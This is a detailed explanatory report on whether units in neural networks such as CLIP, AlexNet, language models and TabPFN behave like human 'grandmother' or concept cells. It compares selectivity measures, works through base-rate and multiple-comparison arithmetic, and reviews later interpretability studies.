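To present the discovery, they set unit 244 beside the Halle Berry cell and a unit from Inception v1, an older image classifier:

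| Input | Halle Berry cell | Unit 244 in CLIP | Unit 483 in Inception v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Berry, in and out of costume | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | Faces of people in general |
| Drawings | Berry | Spider-Man, and spider-themed icons | No significant response to drawn faces |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and other words | No significant response |

Comparing CLIP's unit 244 with Inception v1's unit 483 exaggerates the contrast, because the two differ in both training and subject. Inception v1 learned from category labels instead of captions, and unit 483 detects people in general rather than one individual. A better control would have been a unit for one individual in a network trained without captions. Goh and colleagues expect such units to exist in face-recognition software, but think they would respond only to the face.

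The Halle Berry cell did not respond to other Catwomen, but unit 244 responds to real spiders, which share a word and a theme with Spider-Man. It also responds to Peter Parker and to heroes and villains from fifty years of Spider-Man comics and films. By the strict definition it is not a grandmother cell, and "Spider-Man" is only one possible name for it.

The written words in the table are pictures of words, which the image encoder has to read. Goh and colleagues leave the text encoder out of the comparison because the two encoders are trained to agree, so a match between them is unsurprising. A unit for positivity responds to pictures of "Thank you", "Merci" and "Danke", but the researchers found no case in which the network recognized the meaning of a word in a non-Latin script.

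### The missing Halle Berry unit

Goh and colleagues report no Halle Berry unit in CLIP and mention her only as the subject of the human cell. They also found no exact counterpart of the Jennifer Aniston cell, although a unit for the television series *Friends* fires for her.

CLIP represents the vast majority of the people it recognizes with a combination of units, often units for related subjects, rather than a dedicated one. The Trump unit, for example, helps represent Mike Pence, Donald Trump's vice president. Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. Other models had units for people such as Lady Gaga, Jesus or Hitler. Whether a person has a unit seems to depend partly on chance, and also on how common they are in the training data and how strongly people react to them. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and the researchers think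 that data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton unit as well.

An artificial Halle Berry neuron does exist, though, and it predates CLIP. Kim, Hannan and Kenyon (2017), in *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons*, trained a network on photographs of faces, each paired with a picture of the person's printed name. Active units in their network suppress others that represent similar things, so few are active at once. After training, they fed the network 75 pairs of Halle Berry's face and name and 75 random pairs. One of the 512 units in the layer that combines faces and names, number 326, stood out for Berry. It responded to her face alone and to her name alone, and it was more active for Berry as Catwoman than for Anne Hathaway or Michelle Pfeiffer in the same role. Applying a threshold to this one unit's activity identified her face with nearly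 90 percent accuracy.

The experiment is weaker evidence for a Halle Berry neuron than the name suggests, because the researchers chose the training data to make one more likely. They added pictures of Berry from the internet until she had 370 of the 5,763 faces, more than anyone except George W. Bush, because they reasoned that frequent faces are more likely to get a unit. Names always appeared in the same typeface and size, so a unit could learn "Halle Berry" as a fixed shape without being able to read. The more general result is that 306 of the competitive network's 512 units responded to both faces and names, compared with only 27 in an ordinary network of the same layout.

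The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* was wrong to call CLIP the first artificial network with demonstrated multimodal neurons, because units that respond to both pictures and words were already known. Goh and colleagues had acknowledged that earlier models might contain some. Nobody appears to have documented another Halle Berry unit since 2017, in CLIP or any other network.

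### The Donald Trump study

The images that activate a unit most strongly make it look more selective than it is, because they leave out everything that activates it moderately. Goh and colleagues therefore divided the Trump unit's full activation range, from most negative to most positive, into equal bands and drew a fixed number of images for each band from a set that resembled the training data. Very high activations are so rare that filling the top bands requires checking millions of images.

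They ended up with about 650 images. A person who could not see the activations sorted them by hand into categories chosen with the hypothesis about the unit in mind. The share of each category within an activation band estimates the probability that an image shows Trump, another politician, or something else, given that the unit's activation is in that band.

More than 90 percent of the images that activated the Trump unit above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump. That threshold isn't comparable to the threshold of five in the 2005 experiment, because unit activations have far thicker tails than a normal distribution, in which a value of 30 would never occur in practice. The 90 percent also covers a broad category that includes Trump's slogans and merchandise. The unit responds to photographs, effigies and caricatures of him, and to "Make America Great Again" hats and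 the words "The Wall".

The plot groups images by how strongly they activate the unit, so it would not reveal pictures of Trump that leave the unit near zero, where they would be lost among a huge number of unrelated images. The researchers therefore also started with pictures of known people and measured the activations. They searched the internet for pictures of eleven people "giving a speech at a microphone", discarded those without a clear view of the face, and took the median activation for each person. Everyone was doing the same thing, so podiums and microphones can't explain the differences. Trump had the highest median. Pence and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also activated the unit, but more weakly. The other people tested included Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama, Steve Jobs and Nelson Mandela. Goh and colleagues were struck by how well the activations matched an informal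 sense of who is associated with Trump.

The experiment used only clear portraits, so it can't show how often the unit misses Trump in a crowd or in the background. Nick Cammarata, who made the plots, also labelled more than 1,500 images for this unit and a few others, and the paper doesn't mention a second labeller checking the categories.

The Trump neuron's strongest negative activations came from musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, Martin Luther King Jr. and symbols like the rainbow flag. Only four images in the sample concerned Black or gay rights, so the researchers searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and tested the top ten images for each, without checking the activations first. Most produced activations roughly three to six standard deviations below zero. Specific symbols, such as rainbow flags and photographs of King, were consistently at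 −4 or lower, while a picture of several Black teenagers with raised fists was at about −2.5.

These negative values are measured before ReLU, so the next layer receives the same zero for a rainbow flag as for a picture that makes the unit only slightly negative. They reflect what the unit's incoming weights have learned from captions, but they don't show that the rest of the network uses the distinction or treats civil rights as the opposite of Trump.

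The Trump unit is also easier to interpret than some others. Goh and colleagues made the same kind of plot for a unit that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", using more than 400 labelled images. At high activations, the images showed flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are much more common, most of them showed people of African descent. Naming the unit from its strongest images alone would miss what it responds to most of the time.

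### A topic feature, not a concept neuron

Goh and colleagues reject the term "grandmother neuron" because their units also respond to related concepts. The Barack Obama unit fires weakly for Michelle Obama, and a unit for morning fires for pictures of breakfast. They are also wary of "concept neuron", which they say "might encourage people to overinterpret these artificial neurons". They compare the units to topic features in word embeddings.

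A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers. Software learns these lists from large amounts of text, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. A topic feature is one number that is high for all the words on a subject, such as "church", "bishop" and "hymn". On this view, a Trump unit measures how Trump-related a picture is. The researchers describe it as a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak.

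"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" gives some direct evidence for comparing CLIP's image encoder to a word embedding. The researchers turned words into pictures, ran them through the encoder, and subtracted the average over all words to remove what the pictures had in common as black text on white. Similar words then had similar activations. In a conventional word embedding, the closest words to "France" are other countries, such as Austria, Belgium and Germany. In CLIP they are "French", "Francis" and "Paris", followed by words like "Les" and "Des", which don't name countries but would appear on the same page as "France".

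The topic reading fits unit 244 well because a single theme accounts for the spiders, the villains and the hero. I find it less decisive for the Trump unit. Under Bowers's defence of grandmother cells, that unit could stand for Trump and respond to Pence only as a side effect. The activations fit both readings, so it would help to know whether a weak response makes the network more likely to match the picture with a caption about Trump or one about Pence.

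### What later work has confirmed and revised

Later studies confirm that CLIP groups images by meaning. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) describes a 2022 study in which Ghiasi and colleagues found features for death and for music whose images had no visual similarity. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports colour units that respond to both colours and words, some of them in earlier layers than the one Goh and colleagues studied. The comparison with the brain has also broadly held up. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) tests whether pictures that a network represents as similar also produce similar activity in brain scans. Networks trained on both images and text consistently did better than those trained on only one. But a brain scan pools the activity of a very large number of cells, so this can't show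 that either the brain or the network has a unit for a person.

The main revision concerns how closely each unit is tied to a single concept. Most people who use CLIP now use versions whose image encoder is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, instead of a convolutional network. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) traced how each unit in such an encoder affects the final list of numbers through the layers in between. Each unit had a significant effect on fewer than 2 percent of images. This is weaker evidence of selectivity than it may seem, because the test images came from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and 2 percent of it is as many pictures as 20 whole categories.

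CLIP puts images and captions in the same space, so the researchers could also describe each unit's effect as a combination of short texts. The texts for a single unit often had little in common. One unit's texts described a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a caricature of a celebrity and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. Many units also encoded the same concept. This suggests that a person unit like the one for Trump would be an exception in a transformer version of CLIP, but one could still exist, since the study described units in general and did not search for people.

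*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, finding that the images that activate units most strongly mix several subjects. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features were easier to interpret than the units, and included blond hair and images that contain text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach et al. (2025) also found that such features are much closer than the units to having a single meaning, using a benchmark based on people's judgements in a large user study.

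However, a feature extracted by a second network is not a unit of CLIP, and it may lose the property that made the Spider-Man unit interesting. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, cite a study that applied sparse autoencoders to the shared space of images and text and found that most features responded to only one of the two. They therefore built sparseness into CLIP itself by applying ReLU to its output vectors and making them 72 times as long, with 55,296 entries. In the version they used for most of their analysis, only 0.47 percent of the entries, about 260, were active for a typical input. That version classified images about as well as an ordinary CLIP model they trained for comparison.

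Their smaller experiments suggest a possible reason why a single unit might come to represent a concept. With ReLU, the number of active entries levelled off as the researchers lengthened the list, whereas without it every entry stayed active at every length. ReLU keeps units from going below zero, so they can't cancel each other's contributions, which may make it easier for each to represent a part of the meaning. This result is for the final output, though, and unit 244 is one step earlier.

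Assistants that answer questions about pictures often combine a CLIP-like encoder with a language model. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorts the 352,226 units of one such system by the type of input they respond to. About 5.5 percent were multimodal with a probability above 80 percent, another 5.4 percent were visual, and 14.2 percent were text units. Most did not fall clearly into any class. The labels describe the type of input, not its subject, so a multimodal unit could respond to food in general.

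*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the Trump study, but it covers only text. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues searched seven language models for units that stand for a named person, place or thing. They gave a model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and measured how many standard deviations each unit's activation at the end of the name was from its usual value. They then scored each unit by squaring its average across the prompts and dividing by the spread. A unit with values of 10 and 12 on two prompts has an average of 11 and a spread of 1, so it scores 121. A unit with 20 and 4 has a higher average, 12, but a spread of 8, so it scores only 18.

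The researchers took the top unit for each of 200 names. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, they multiplied the Obama unit's activation by −3, which reverses its effect. The model's score on facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score on Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 units, 131 passed a test of this kind, including 26 of the 48 for people, who did not include Halle Berry. The Obama unit also remained the top unit for most misspellings of his name, which suggests it does not depend on one exact spelling. The evidence that the units mattered was weaker in the other models.

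The list of units should be read with caution because some names share a unit. The same unit ranked first for Madrid and for the football club Atlético de Madrid, and it passed the test for both. Japan and the Empire of Japan also share a unit, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured the activation at the end of the name. Their score rewards a unit for responding strongly and steadily to one name but doesn't penalize it for responding to another.

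## Selectivity: does the unit respond to one concept only?

The score that Yona and colleagues used doesn't measure how the unit responds to everything other than the concept, which is half of selectivity. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine the responses to the concept and to everything else in one number. These measures often give conflicting results, so the same unit can be a near-perfect detector by one measure and a useless one by another.

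Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of selectivity on the same units of AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They recorded 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers, using the 721,536 training photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. The measures disagree most clearly on unit 1199 in layer fc6, which seems to detect monarch butterflies.

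### The monarch butterfly unit

Of the 721,536 photographs, 1,241 show monarchs. Unit 1199's activation is zero for nearly 600,000 of the photographs, averages 39.2 for monarchs, and peaks at 95.

| Measure | Formula | Unit 1199 for monarchs |
|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Lowest activation for the concept − highest activation for anything else (localist if above 0) | Below 0 |
| Precision in the top 60 | Images of the concept among the 60 strongest ÷ 60 | 0.98 |
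| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) | (mean for the concept − mean for the rest) ÷ (mean for the concept + mean for the rest) | 0.92 |
| Recall at perfect precision | Images of the concept that rank above every other image ÷ all images of the concept | At most 0.05 |
| Informedness | Recall − false positive rate, at the threshold where this is highest | 0.82 |
| Overlap score of Network Dissection | Pixels where the concept is present and the unit is active ÷ pixels where either is true | Not measured |

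Localist selectivity is the strictest measure. If it is above zero, you can tell without error from the activation alone whether the concept is present. Gale and colleagues used it in their 2018 study of small networks, where each class had 50 of the 500 patterns. A unit with no preference would have its 50 highest activations on the patterns of a given class less than once in 10⁶⁹ tries, so luck can't explain a localist unit. But a single mislabelled photograph is enough to make a unit fail, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish a near miss from a unit with no preference. None of the 5,210 units passed, and unit 1199 wasn't close, since its activation was zero for 72 of the monarchs.

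In 2015 Bolei Zhou and colleagues identified what they called object detectors by measuring precision among the images that activated each unit most. They showed people each unit's top 60 images and counted the unit as a detector if more than three-quarters showed the same thing. Unit 1199 easily meets this standard, because 59 of its top 60 images are monarchs. But there are 1,241 monarchs in total, so its recall at that threshold is about 5 percent. The measure excludes every image below the top 60, including the other 1,182 monarchs.

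CCMAS compares averages, so it uses every image but ignores how the activations are spread. Gale and colleagues show that a unit gets the maximum score of 1 if it responds to a single photograph in a class and to nothing else. A unit whose highest activations all come from one class can score close to zero if it is also quite active for everything else. For example, a mean activation of 0.9 for the class and 0.8 for all other images gives a CCMAS of 0.06.

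A unit can have a high CCMAS for more than one class. One unit in layer fc7 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was orangutans.

Recall at perfect precision is the fraction of a concept's images that rank above the first wrong one. A unit that scores 1 is localist. One of the top 60 images for unit 1199 is not a monarch, so its score is at most 59 out of 1,241. The best score of any unit was 0.08, for another monarch unit. Because a single wrong image can change the score a lot, Gale and colleagues repeated the measurement, allowing up to 5 percent of the top-ranked images to be wrong. The scores were still low.

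Informedness accounts for both misses and false alarms. It is 0 for a unit that fires equally often whether or not the concept is present, and 1 for a perfect detector. Unit 1199 scores 0.82 at its best threshold, so it must fire for at least 82 percent of monarch images. But Gale and colleagues report that more than 99 percent of the images above this threshold were not monarchs.

The 99 percent is the share of the unit's firings that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. They call this share a false alarm rate, but that term usually means the false positive rate, the share of images without the concept that make the unit fire. The false positive rate can't be above 18 percent here, because recall is at most 100 percent and is 82 points higher than the false positive rate.

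The 99 percent figure also seems slightly too high. The unit's activation is zero for 72 monarchs, so its recall is at most 94.2 percent. That limits the false positive rate to 12.2 percent, or about 88,000 photographs. If the unit fires for all of those and for the remaining 1,169 monarchs, 98.7 percent of its firings are wrong. The correction is small, but calling this share a false positive rate is misleading, because a false positive rate of 99 percent would mean that the unit fires for almost every photograph without a monarch.

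### Bus detectors

Network Dissection is a method for finding which concepts the filters of a convolutional network detect. It uses 60,000 images with labels that mark where each of more than a thousand concepts appears, and measures how well a filter's active area overlaps with each concept. The overlap score, intersection over union (IoU), is lower if the filter misses parts of the concept or is active elsewhere.

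The cut-off for calling a filter a detector is only 0.04. A filter with equal precision and recall reaches this score when both are about 7.7 percent.

Gale and colleagues checked 49 filters that Network Dissection had classed as bus detectors in three networks, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from the bus categories. Of the 100 images that activated the best filter most strongly, 58 showed a bus. Nine filters had no buses in their top 100 images, including the filter with the highest overlap score for buses in one of the networks.

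All 49 filters were more active on average for buses than for other things, so they do carry some information about buses. The test may be slightly unfair because ImageNet gives each photograph only one category, so a bus in the background of a street scene would count as a mistake. That is unlikely to explain the nine filters without a single bus.

### Rare concepts and the base rate

Unit 1199 has high informedness and very low precision because monarchs are rare in the collection. Precision depends on recall, the false positive rate and the base rate (the share of images that show the concept).

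Suppose there are N images, the base rate is b, recall is R and the false positive rate is F. Then bN images show the concept, and the unit fires for R × bN of them. The other (1 − b)N images don't show it, and the unit fires for F × (1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct firings by all firings cancels N:

precision = Rb / (Rb + F(1 − b))

Suppose a unit fires for 95 percent of the pictures of Halle Berry and 1 percent of all other pictures, and she appears in one picture in 100,000. Among 100 million pictures, 1,000 show her, and the unit fires for 950 of them. It also fires for 1 percent of the other 99,999,000, or 999,990 pictures. Its precision, the share of the pictures it fires for that show her, is 950 out of 1,000,940, or about 0.1 percent.

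Even so, the unit would do very well on the ROC analysis that Quian Quiroga's team used in 2005. Joining the point for 95 percent recall and 1 percent false positives to the two ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.97 underneath, compared with 0.99 for the Halle Berry cell.

In a test session like the one in the Halle Berry study, with seven pictures of Berry among 87, the unit's precision would be about 89 percent. Precision measured on a small test set in which the concept is common is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

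For half of this unit's firings to be correct, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 105,000. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is this low would take about 316,000 pictures without Halle Berry, and the unit could not fire for any of them.

### Whether weak firings matter

One reply is that these calculations count weak and strong firings equally. Later layers multiply a unit's activation by their weights, so an activation of 2 has a twentieth of the direct effect of an activation of 40. On this view, a unit for a rare concept should be judged at high activations, as Goh and colleagues did with the Trump unit.

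A rough test using the figures for unit 1199 supports the reply. The unit's mean for monarchs is 39.2 and its CCMAS is 0.92, so its mean for all other images is 39.2 × 0.08 / 1.92, or about 1.6. Its average output for a photograph without a monarch is therefore about a twenty-fourth of its average output for a monarch.

But there are 580 other photographs for every monarch photograph. Multiplying each mean by the number of images gives a total activation of about 49,000 for monarchs and nearly 1.2 million for everything else. Weighting firings by their strength therefore raises the monarchs' share from just under 1 percent to only about 4 percent.

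The mean of 1.6 is also low because the unit outputs zero for most images. When it fires for something other than a monarch, its activation averages roughly 10, about a quarter of its mean for monarchs. Whether an activation of 10 changes the network's answer depends on the weights that follow, so finding out requires an experiment that switches the unit off.

The reply also doesn't help with recall. About 95 percent of the monarchs fall below the range where the unit is almost always right. AlexNet classified all of them correctly, including the 72 that left the unit at zero, so it must have had other ways to recognize a monarch. I agree that very high activations are good evidence of a monarch. But a researcher who judges a unit only at high activations should limit the claim to that range and report the share of the concept's images that reach it.

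### Which measures hold up

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures that researchers use to score a description of a unit, such as "monarch butterflies". They reasoned that a good measure should give a worse description a lower score, so they took the right labels for each unit and made them worse in two ways.

In one test they removed half of the concept's labels at random, as if someone had described a unit for cats as a unit for black cats. In the other they added wrong labels at random until the concept had twice as many labels, as if someone had described the same unit as a unit for animals. They ran both tests on units in image and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90 percent of units in every version of the tests.

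The five measures that passed were the overlap score, the F1 score, the area under the precision-recall curve, the Pearson correlation between activations and labels, and cosine similarity. Since the overlap score passed, the problem with the bus detectors comes from the low cut-off rather than from the measure. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), is high only if precision P and recall R are both high. The researchers warn that cosine similarity is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

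For unit 1199, F1 is low both when only the top 60 images count as firing, which gives high precision (F1 about 0.09), and when every activation above zero counts, which gives high recall (F1 about 0.02).

Checking only the strongest images failed, because adding wrong labels did not lower the score for any unit. Oikarinen and colleagues explain why with a unit that fires for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Every image that makes it fire shows an animal, so "animal" gets a perfect score, as does the correct answer, "pet". They call this measure recall because they treat the description as a prediction of when the unit fires. This report treats the unit as the detector, so here the same measure is precision.

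The area under the ROC curve also failed. With the unit treated as the detector, as in the 2005 experiment, removing half of the labels lowered the score for only 53 percent of the real units. Balanced accuracy, a rescaled form of informedness, failed the same test.

The area under the ROC curve fails as a test of selectivity for rare concepts because it barely falls when a unit also responds to a second one, whose images are a tiny share of all the others. Suppose a unit fires only for pictures of Halle Berry and one other person, equally strongly for every picture of either, and each person appears in one picture in 100,000. Its area for Berry would be 0.999995, although half of its firings would be for the other person.

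A poor choice of images can make even a good measure unreliable. Researchers who study language models often save effort by scoring a unit on a sample in which half the inputs are those that activate it most strongly and half are random. With this kind of sample, adding wrong labels lowered the correlation for only 60 percent of units, down from 99.9 percent. The sample makes the concept seem much more common than it is and contains very few of the moderate activations where most mistakes occur.

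Oikarinen and colleagues also checked the measures on units whose concept they knew, such as the output units of a classifier. Correlation was best at ranking the correct description above wrong ones, and checking only the images that activate a unit most strongly was among the weaker methods. They present the two label tests as necessary but not sufficient, so a high score on one of the five passing measures doesn't by itself show that a unit is a concept neuron.

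### Searching many units for many concepts

Researchers usually search many units and many concepts for the best match, so some matches will look good by chance.

The layer of CLIP that contains the Spider-Man unit has about 2,560 units. Suppose a researcher tests each unit on each of 1,000 famous people and counts a match whenever the result would occur by chance less than one time in 100. Even if no unit had anything to do with any of these people, about 25,600 of the 2.56 million tests would be matches, an average of about 26 units per person and ten people per unit.

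The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here lowering it from 1 in 100 to about 4 in a billion. The 2005 test used 99 random sets, so it could not give a probability below 1 in 100. Getting below the corrected threshold would take about 256 million random sets.

It is easier to search with one half of the images and test the selected units on the other half, because each person then needs only one new test. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend separate data, because a description should not be scored on the images it was based on.

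In a 2009 experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in them. They had not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar test on BERT, a language model, after replacing its learned weights with random ones. With 300 sentences from film reviews and no correction, several patterns of activation seemed to track whether a review was positive.

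A correction would remove these results. Effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a network with random weights are harder to rule out. For example, most pictures of Spider-Man contain a lot of red and blue, so some units in an untrained network could respond to them more than to other pictures. The remedy is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and count only matches clearly better than the best found there.

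### A corrected search in a model for tables

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, built a correction into their search. They studied TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and gave it records of emergency department patients. The concepts were the diagnoses doctors had recorded. The model has 2,304 units, with 192 in each of its 12 layers.

For each unit and diagnosis, they computed the mutual information, which measures how much the unit's activation tells you about whether the patient has the diagnosis. They then ranked the units. A unit's surprisal for a diagnosis is

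surprisal = −ln(share of units with at least as much mutual information)

The best of the 2,304 units has a surprisal of ln 2,304, or 7.74, and the fifth best has 6.13. Selectivity is the share of a unit's total surprisal that comes from one diagnosis:

selectivity = surprisal for the diagnosis ÷ sum of the unit's surprisals for all diagnoses

A unit with surprisals of 6, 1 and 1 for three diagnoses has a selectivity of 0.75 for the first one. Adding a fourth diagnosis with a surprisal of 4 lowers the selectivity to 0.5, although the unit has not changed. Knauer and Rodner point out that small sets of concepts tend to give higher values.

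The correction for the search takes the smaller of two probabilities, one for surprisal and one for selectivity, and multiplies it by 2NC, where N is the number of units, C is the number of concepts, and 2 is the number of measures tested. The smallest possible probability for surprisal is 1/N, which becomes 2C after the correction. Since this is always above 1, surprisal can never be significant, and the result depends entirely on selectivity. For selectivity s, the probability before correction is (1 − s) to the power of C − 1.

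Knauer and Rodner looked for the most selective unit in each of four prediction tasks. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a unit in the last layer and a category of diagnoses that covers congenital malformations. In another task, a unit reached 0.62 for transport accidents. Both values were significant after the correction, but the highest values in the other two tasks, 0.53 and 0.30, were not. They conclude that they found no grandmother cells.

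The four best matches were all at the broadest of three levels of diagnoses, which has 24 categories, compared with 5,684 at the most detailed level. The selectivity score compares units with one another, so a unit can have a high selectivity and still fire mostly for patients without the diagnosis. A selectivity of 0.73 therefore doesn't mean that 73 percent of the unit's firings are for patients with malformations. The significance tests assume that scores are independent across units and across diagnoses, which Knauer and Rodner acknowledge is a simplification.

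### What the search for name units leaves open

Yona and colleagues ran a much larger search. Qwen2.5-7B has more than 530,000 units of the kind they ranked, and they used only two prompts per name. Their score divides by the spread, so it can be very high when the two activations happen to be almost equal. A unit with activations of 1.00 and 1.01 scores 202, while a unit with activations of 10 and 12 scores only 121. Among half a million units, some are likely to score high by coincidence.

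Two findings suggest that most of the units are not coincidences. Of the 200 units, 131 passed the reversal test, and repeating the search on a version of the model trained further to follow instructions gave the same top unit for 190 of the 200 names.

But neither finding shows how selective the units are. Yona and colleagues measured each unit's usual value with 399 general prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", so a unit could respond to dozens of other names and still be selected. A direct test would be to record each of the 200 units for all 200 names and compute its precision and recall. These 40,000 combinations would take little work compared with the search itself.

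### Perfectly selective units in recurrent networks

Some small networks learn perfectly selective units. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), Bowers and three colleagues trained a recurrent network, which processes items in sequence and keeps a record of earlier ones, to hold several words in memory at once. Many of its hidden units passed the localist test for one letter or word. One was more active for every word with the letter *j* than for any word without it.

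Bowers's explanation is the superposition catastrophe, in which distributed patterns for several things blend into one that can be ambiguous. In the binary scheme, for example, persons 3 and 4 together looked like person 7. Consistent with this, networks that Bowers and his colleagues trained on one letter or word at a time did not develop localist units.

Two years later, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues extended the argument to generalization, the ability to handle new cases. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, they found that their networks could recall lists of new words only when the networks had learned localist units. This goes against the usual view that distributed codes generalize better.

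The explanation would also account for the lack of localist units in AlexNet, since AlexNet only has to name one thing in each photograph. Gale and colleagues consider this possible but note that the recurrent networks were also far smaller, which could be the reason instead.

The 2018 study of small networks suggests a third possibility. Those networks processed one pattern at a time and still learned some localist units, so the superposition catastrophe can't be the only cause. Localist units became more common with heavy use of dropout, a training method that randomly disconnects part of a layer. With 90 percent of the hidden units disconnected at a time, the average number of localist units rose from about 18 to 74, possibly because losing a few units disturbs every distributed pattern but leaves a localist unit intact unless it is itself removed.

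AlexNet has one output unit per class, a design that nearly eliminated localist units in the 2018 study. Its output layer may therefore explain the result as well as its task does.

Unlike AlexNet, CLIP outputs a list of numbers rather than having one output unit per category, and its training pictures and captions often contain several things at once. Both conditions should favour localist units. Yet the Spider-Man and Trump units, the two best-studied in CLIP, also respond to related subjects and so are not localist.

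## Identity: which concept does the unit respond to?

Every measure of selectivity needs a list of the inputs that show the concept, so a researcher has to choose the concept before scoring the unit. Several concepts may fit equally well. If a unit fires for seven photographs of Halle Berry, those are also seven photographs of an Oscar winner and of a woman who played Catwoman. The scores for these labels differ only if the test includes other Oscar winners or other Catwomen.

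### Rival labels

Suppose a unit fires for the poster of the 2004 film *Catwoman*, which shows Berry in costume. The unit might respond to Berry, to the cast of the film, to Catwoman as one particular viewer knows her, or to the sort of picture that people caption with Berry's name. These labels make different predictions for other pictures:

| Picture | Halle Berry | The cast of *Catwoman* | Catwoman as this viewer knows her | Pictures captioned with Berry's name |
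|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film poster | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| A school photograph of Berry | Fires | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| Sharon Stone, who was also in the film | Silent | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| A perfume bottle with Berry's name in the caption | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fires |

The three pictures below the poster would help to choose between these labels, but a hundred more film posters would not. A label needs to be tested on inputs for which competing labels predict a different response.

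To tell two candidate labels apart, a researcher needs pictures that fit only one of them. Suppose a unit fires for 95 percent of the pictures its true label covers and for 2 percent of all others, and a researcher considers "Halle Berry" and "Catwoman" equally likely labels. A poster of Halle Berry as Catwoman fits both, so the odds stay even if the unit fires for 100 such posters. But if the unit is silent for a picture of Michelle Pfeiffer as Catwoman, the odds shift by about 20 to 1 toward "Halle Berry", because silence has a probability of 0.98 under that label and 0.05 under "Catwoman".

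The 2005 control, which used pictures of other Catwomen, was a test of this kind. The unit did not respond to them, which is evidence against "Catwoman" as its concept. It is weaker evidence against "Catwoman as this patient knows her", because a patient who knew the character only from Berry's film might not have recognized the other women as the same character.

Oikarinen and colleagues give a simpler example, a pet unit tested on images of two dogs, a cat and three wild animals. The overlap score is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat". "Animal" would also score 1 if the test left out the wild animals, and so would "dog" if it left out the cat.

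No one can test every alternative to a proposed concept. Kreiman (2019), in *What do neurons really want?*, points out that there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 100 by 100 pixels. Kreiman, a co-author of the 2005 paper, also objects to verbal labels such as "responds preferentially to objects" because they are vague and hard to reject. He would rather have a computer model that predicts the response to any image. Until such a model exists for a cell or unit, its label is only known to fit better than the alternatives that have been tested.

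### The Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple

One signal from the 2005 experiment shows that a label can depend on the viewer as well as the picture. Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded it from a mixture of cells in a patient's left anterior hippocampus. It responded to photographs of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. It also responded to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to other names, such as "Eiffel Tower".

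The patient identified both buildings in the photographs as the Sydney Opera House, so the researchers treated them as one landmark in the ROC analysis. The area under the curve was 0.97. Someone who knew only which buildings the photographs showed would conclude that the unit responded to two concepts.

The choice of label decides what counts as a mistake. A response to the temple is a false positive if the label is "the Sydney Opera House", but a hit if the label is "what this patient takes for the Sydney Opera House". The area under the curve would not help much in choosing between these labels. Suppose a session has 90 pictures, including seven of each building, and the signal responds equally to those 14 and to nothing else. The area is 1 if the buildings count as one landmark, and still 0.96 if the temple counts as something else.

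The signal seems to have followed the patient's belief. It could instead have followed appearance, since the patient presumably confused the buildings because they look alike. The response to the written name counts against this, because the words look nothing like a building. However, the signal came from several cells, so one might have responded to the shape of the buildings and another to the name. That would be quite a coincidence for neighbouring cells that each respond to few things, but a recording from a single cell would have ruled it out.

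A better test would have been to tell the patient that the second building was a temple and then show the photographs again. The response to the temple should have weakened if the signal depended on what the patient believed the building was, and stayed the same if it depended on the building's shape. The paper describes no such follow-up.

A network's output can be used in place of a verbal report of what it identifies in a picture. Suppose CLIP matches a photograph of a Halle Berry impersonator with the caption "a photo of Halle Berry", and matches some photographs of the real Berry with another name. A unit that fires for the impersonator but doesn't fire for the misidentified photographs of Berry follows CLIP's identification instead of the person actually photographed.

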